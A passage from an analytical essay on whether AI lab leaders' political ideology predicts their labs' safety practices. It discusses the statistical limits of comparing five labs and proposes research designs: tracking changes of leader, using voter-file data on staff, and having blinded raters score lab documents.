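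The leaders still disagree about remedies. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for audits and government power to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, who had funded the fight against state AI laws, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen noted that no new laws had followed in the 11 weeks since September.

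This convergence weakens the claim that ideology determines who takes catastrophic risk seriously. Ideology may still shape what leaders want done about the risk, and it may have affected how much they did before the evidence became hard to ignore. The convergence also has little bearing on content moderation, because an accident that changes forecasts about AI agents doesn't settle whether a chatbot should refuse to insult people.

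### Too few labs for statistics

Suppose a researcher adds a sixth lab to the usual five and finds that the three whose leaders favour regulation all have stronger safety frameworks than the three whose leaders oppose it. There are 20 ways to choose three labs from six, so if ideology had no effect and every arrangement were equally likely, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. That is a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though it is the strongest result this comparison could produce.

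| Labs | Split | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

A comparison of this kind can never reach a p-value of 0.05 with the actual five labs. Ranking the labs would help in principle, because five labs can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match would have a p-value of 1/120. But the researcher would have to rank the leaders' politics before looking at the labs' records, and Altman's changes of position make that difficult.

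Testing many combinations makes it more likely that at least one will show a perfect split by chance. Four dimensions of ideology and five kinds of harm give 20 possible comparisons. If each had a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect split and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Collecting more data on each lab does not solve this problem, because thousands of conversations with Grok measure Grok more precisely but do not add another company to the comparison.

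A low p-value would not rule out the rival explanations. If the three labs that favour regulation also sell mainly to businesses, the ideological and commercial explanations predict the same result.

### Better ways to find out

Following one lab through a change of leader avoids some of these problems, because its products and customers usually change more slowly than its chief executive. Suppose a lab's refusal rate on political questions falls from 30% to 18% after a new leader arrives, while the rate at similar labs falls from 28% to 24%. The estimated effect of the change is:

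(18 − 30) − (24 − 28) = −8 percentage points

Subtracting the change at other labs removes trends that affect all labs, such as a new law, but not the effect of whatever made the leader leave. Deaths and planned retirements are therefore the most useful cases. Hassabis's move from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind in 2026 is a possible but weak case, because he remains Alphabet's chief scientist.

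Voter files would cover many more staff than donation records do. If researchers could find a party registration for 35% of the employees at a lab of 5,000, they would have 1,750 people to study, compared with about 70 traceable donors at Anthropic in early 2026. Registration dates would also help separate selection from socialisation, because they show which party people had chosen before they joined. Researchers could compare safety and product teams within one lab, since both have the same owner and customers. Voter files would still miss foreign staff, and researchers should publish only group totals, since naming employees and their parties could expose them to retaliation.

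A third improvement would be to hide each lab's identity from the people scoring its documents. A rater who knows the source may read a vague sentence as evasive if it comes from xAI but cautious if it comes from Anthropic. An assistant could remove the names of companies, products and executives, and two raters could then independently score each document for each kind of harm. Their agreement should be well above chance. If they agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by guessing, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6, which most researchers would consider acceptable but not excellent.

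The raters should also guess which of the five companies wrote each document. If they are right much more than a fifth of the time, the disguise has failed, which is quite likely for a text as distinctive as Claude's constitution.
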